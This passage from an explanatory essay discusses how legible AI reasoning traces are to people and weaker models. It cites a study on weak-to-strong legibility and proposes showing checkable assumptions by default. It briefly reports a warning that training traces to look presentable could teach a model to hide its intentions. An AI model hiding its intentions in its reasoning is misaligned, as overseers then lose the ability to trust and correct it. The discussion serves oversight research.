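But reading a full trace takes a lot of effort for a non-expert, as some participants told Fernandes and colleagues, and traces from more capable models may be no easier to read. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker AI models parts of 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Traces from the highest-performing models were among the least useful. People may do better or worse with them, but these traces evidently leave out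 steps that a weaker reader needs.

Showing raw reasoning traces to customers also gives developers a reason to train them to look presentable. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any such training could make a model less accurate and teach it to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a separate model to turn it into a readable justification.

Products could combine these approaches by showing the model's assumptions and evidence a reader can check next to the answer, while keeping the full trace available for anyone who wants it. Most people would probably never open the trace, so what they see by default has to be enough for them to know when to call the pharmacist.
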